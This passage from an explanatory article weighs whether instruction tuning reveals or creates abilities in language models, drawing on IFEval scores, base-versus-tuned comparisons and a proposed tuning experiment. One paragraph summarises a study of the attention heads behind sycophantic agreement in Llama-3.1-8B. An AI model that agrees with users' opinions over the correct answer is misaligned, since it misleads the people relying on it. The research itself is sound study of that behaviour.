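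They also applied their methods to untrained networks and to fully trained chat models. The best IFEval score was 26.6% with an untrained version of OLMo 3 7B and 68.5% with the pretrained one, so pretraining contributes a great deal. If the two groups scored the test in similar ways, the Mistral model tuned only on reasoning problems met IFEval's conditions no more often than the untrained OLMo model.

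Later training also mattered. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the best score from any program tested was 49.6% with the pretrained version and 70.5% with the chat version. But the later training of both models included the benchmark's own training data, so some of the improvement may be specific to this test.

Program length also doesn't account for how long the program runs. A short program containing the rules of chess can become a strong player by playing millions of games against itself, a skill it didn't have at the start. The programs in this study ran for far less time, but those that train the model may still create something that their length doesn't reflect.

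### What changes inside the model

Several studies from 2026 compare base and tuned models more directly, and most find that tuning changes how a model uses information more than what information it has. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models had to keep track of objects in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It didn't help on an implicit version of the task, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

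Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that tuning could hide an ability. When models had to reason through school mathematics problems without examples, base models consistently did better than tuned ones, by up to 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The tuned models caught up only when the prompt contained worked examples. So a difference in performance between a base model and its tuned version, in either direction, may reflect the prompt as much as the ability.

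*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked at the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve a user's opinion or the correct answer. Seven of the ten most important early heads in the tuned model were also in the base model's top ten, as were nine of the ten most important late heads. The early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning. Here, tuning seems to have strengthened existing parts of the network instead of building new ones.

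Sometimes a model has the parts of an ability, but they don't work together until it has seen instructions. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that the base versions of Gemma 2 have an internal direction that represents analogy, but strengthening it affects what the model writes only in the tuned versions. The base version of Qwen2.5 falls in between, which the paper attributes to instruction data in its pretraining text. This is only a plausible guess, because the two model families differ in many other ways. If tuning connects an existing representation to the model's output, both sides of the dispute are partly right.

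*Represented but misread* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which later training made models worse at judging texts. The researchers could swap the internal representation of a text between the base and tuned versions, from the middle of the network onwards, without changing the judgement. The difference arose afterwards, where the model produced its answer. But the paper also cites a study in which later training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing, which the base version lacked. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) finds that instruction tuning changes how models process repeated information, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

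### Experiments that could settle the dispute

For ordinary requests, response tuning is the best test of whether instruction tuning reveals the ability or creates it. It trains a model on responses without their instructions, so it can't teach the model which response fits which instruction. The models still responded sensibly, so they must have learned most of this in pretraining. The string-replacement experiment can't test the question, because its models had no pretrained ability for tuning to reveal.

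For requests with several conditions, the evidence favors the view that instruction tuning creates the ability. Zhao and colleagues tuned chat models that already answered requests, so greater willingness to answer can't explain why examples of combined skills helped so much more than examples of single skills. A supporter of the writer account could reply that the combined examples selected a more careful writer who checks every condition. Ruling this out would require showing that the base model can't meet the conditions under any prompt, which is much harder than showing that it usually doesn't.

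A better test would start from a base model whose pretraining text is public and contains no deliberate instruction data. Researchers could tune one copy on responses alone, another on instructions with one condition, and a third on instructions with several, using the same number of examples and responses of similar quality for each. They would then test all three on new combinations of conditions that a program can check. If the copy tuned only on responses did as well as the others, pretraining must have taught the model to combine conditions. If only the third copy could write the limerick and leave out the sender's name, tuning would have taught it something the other copies had not learned from the same pretraining.
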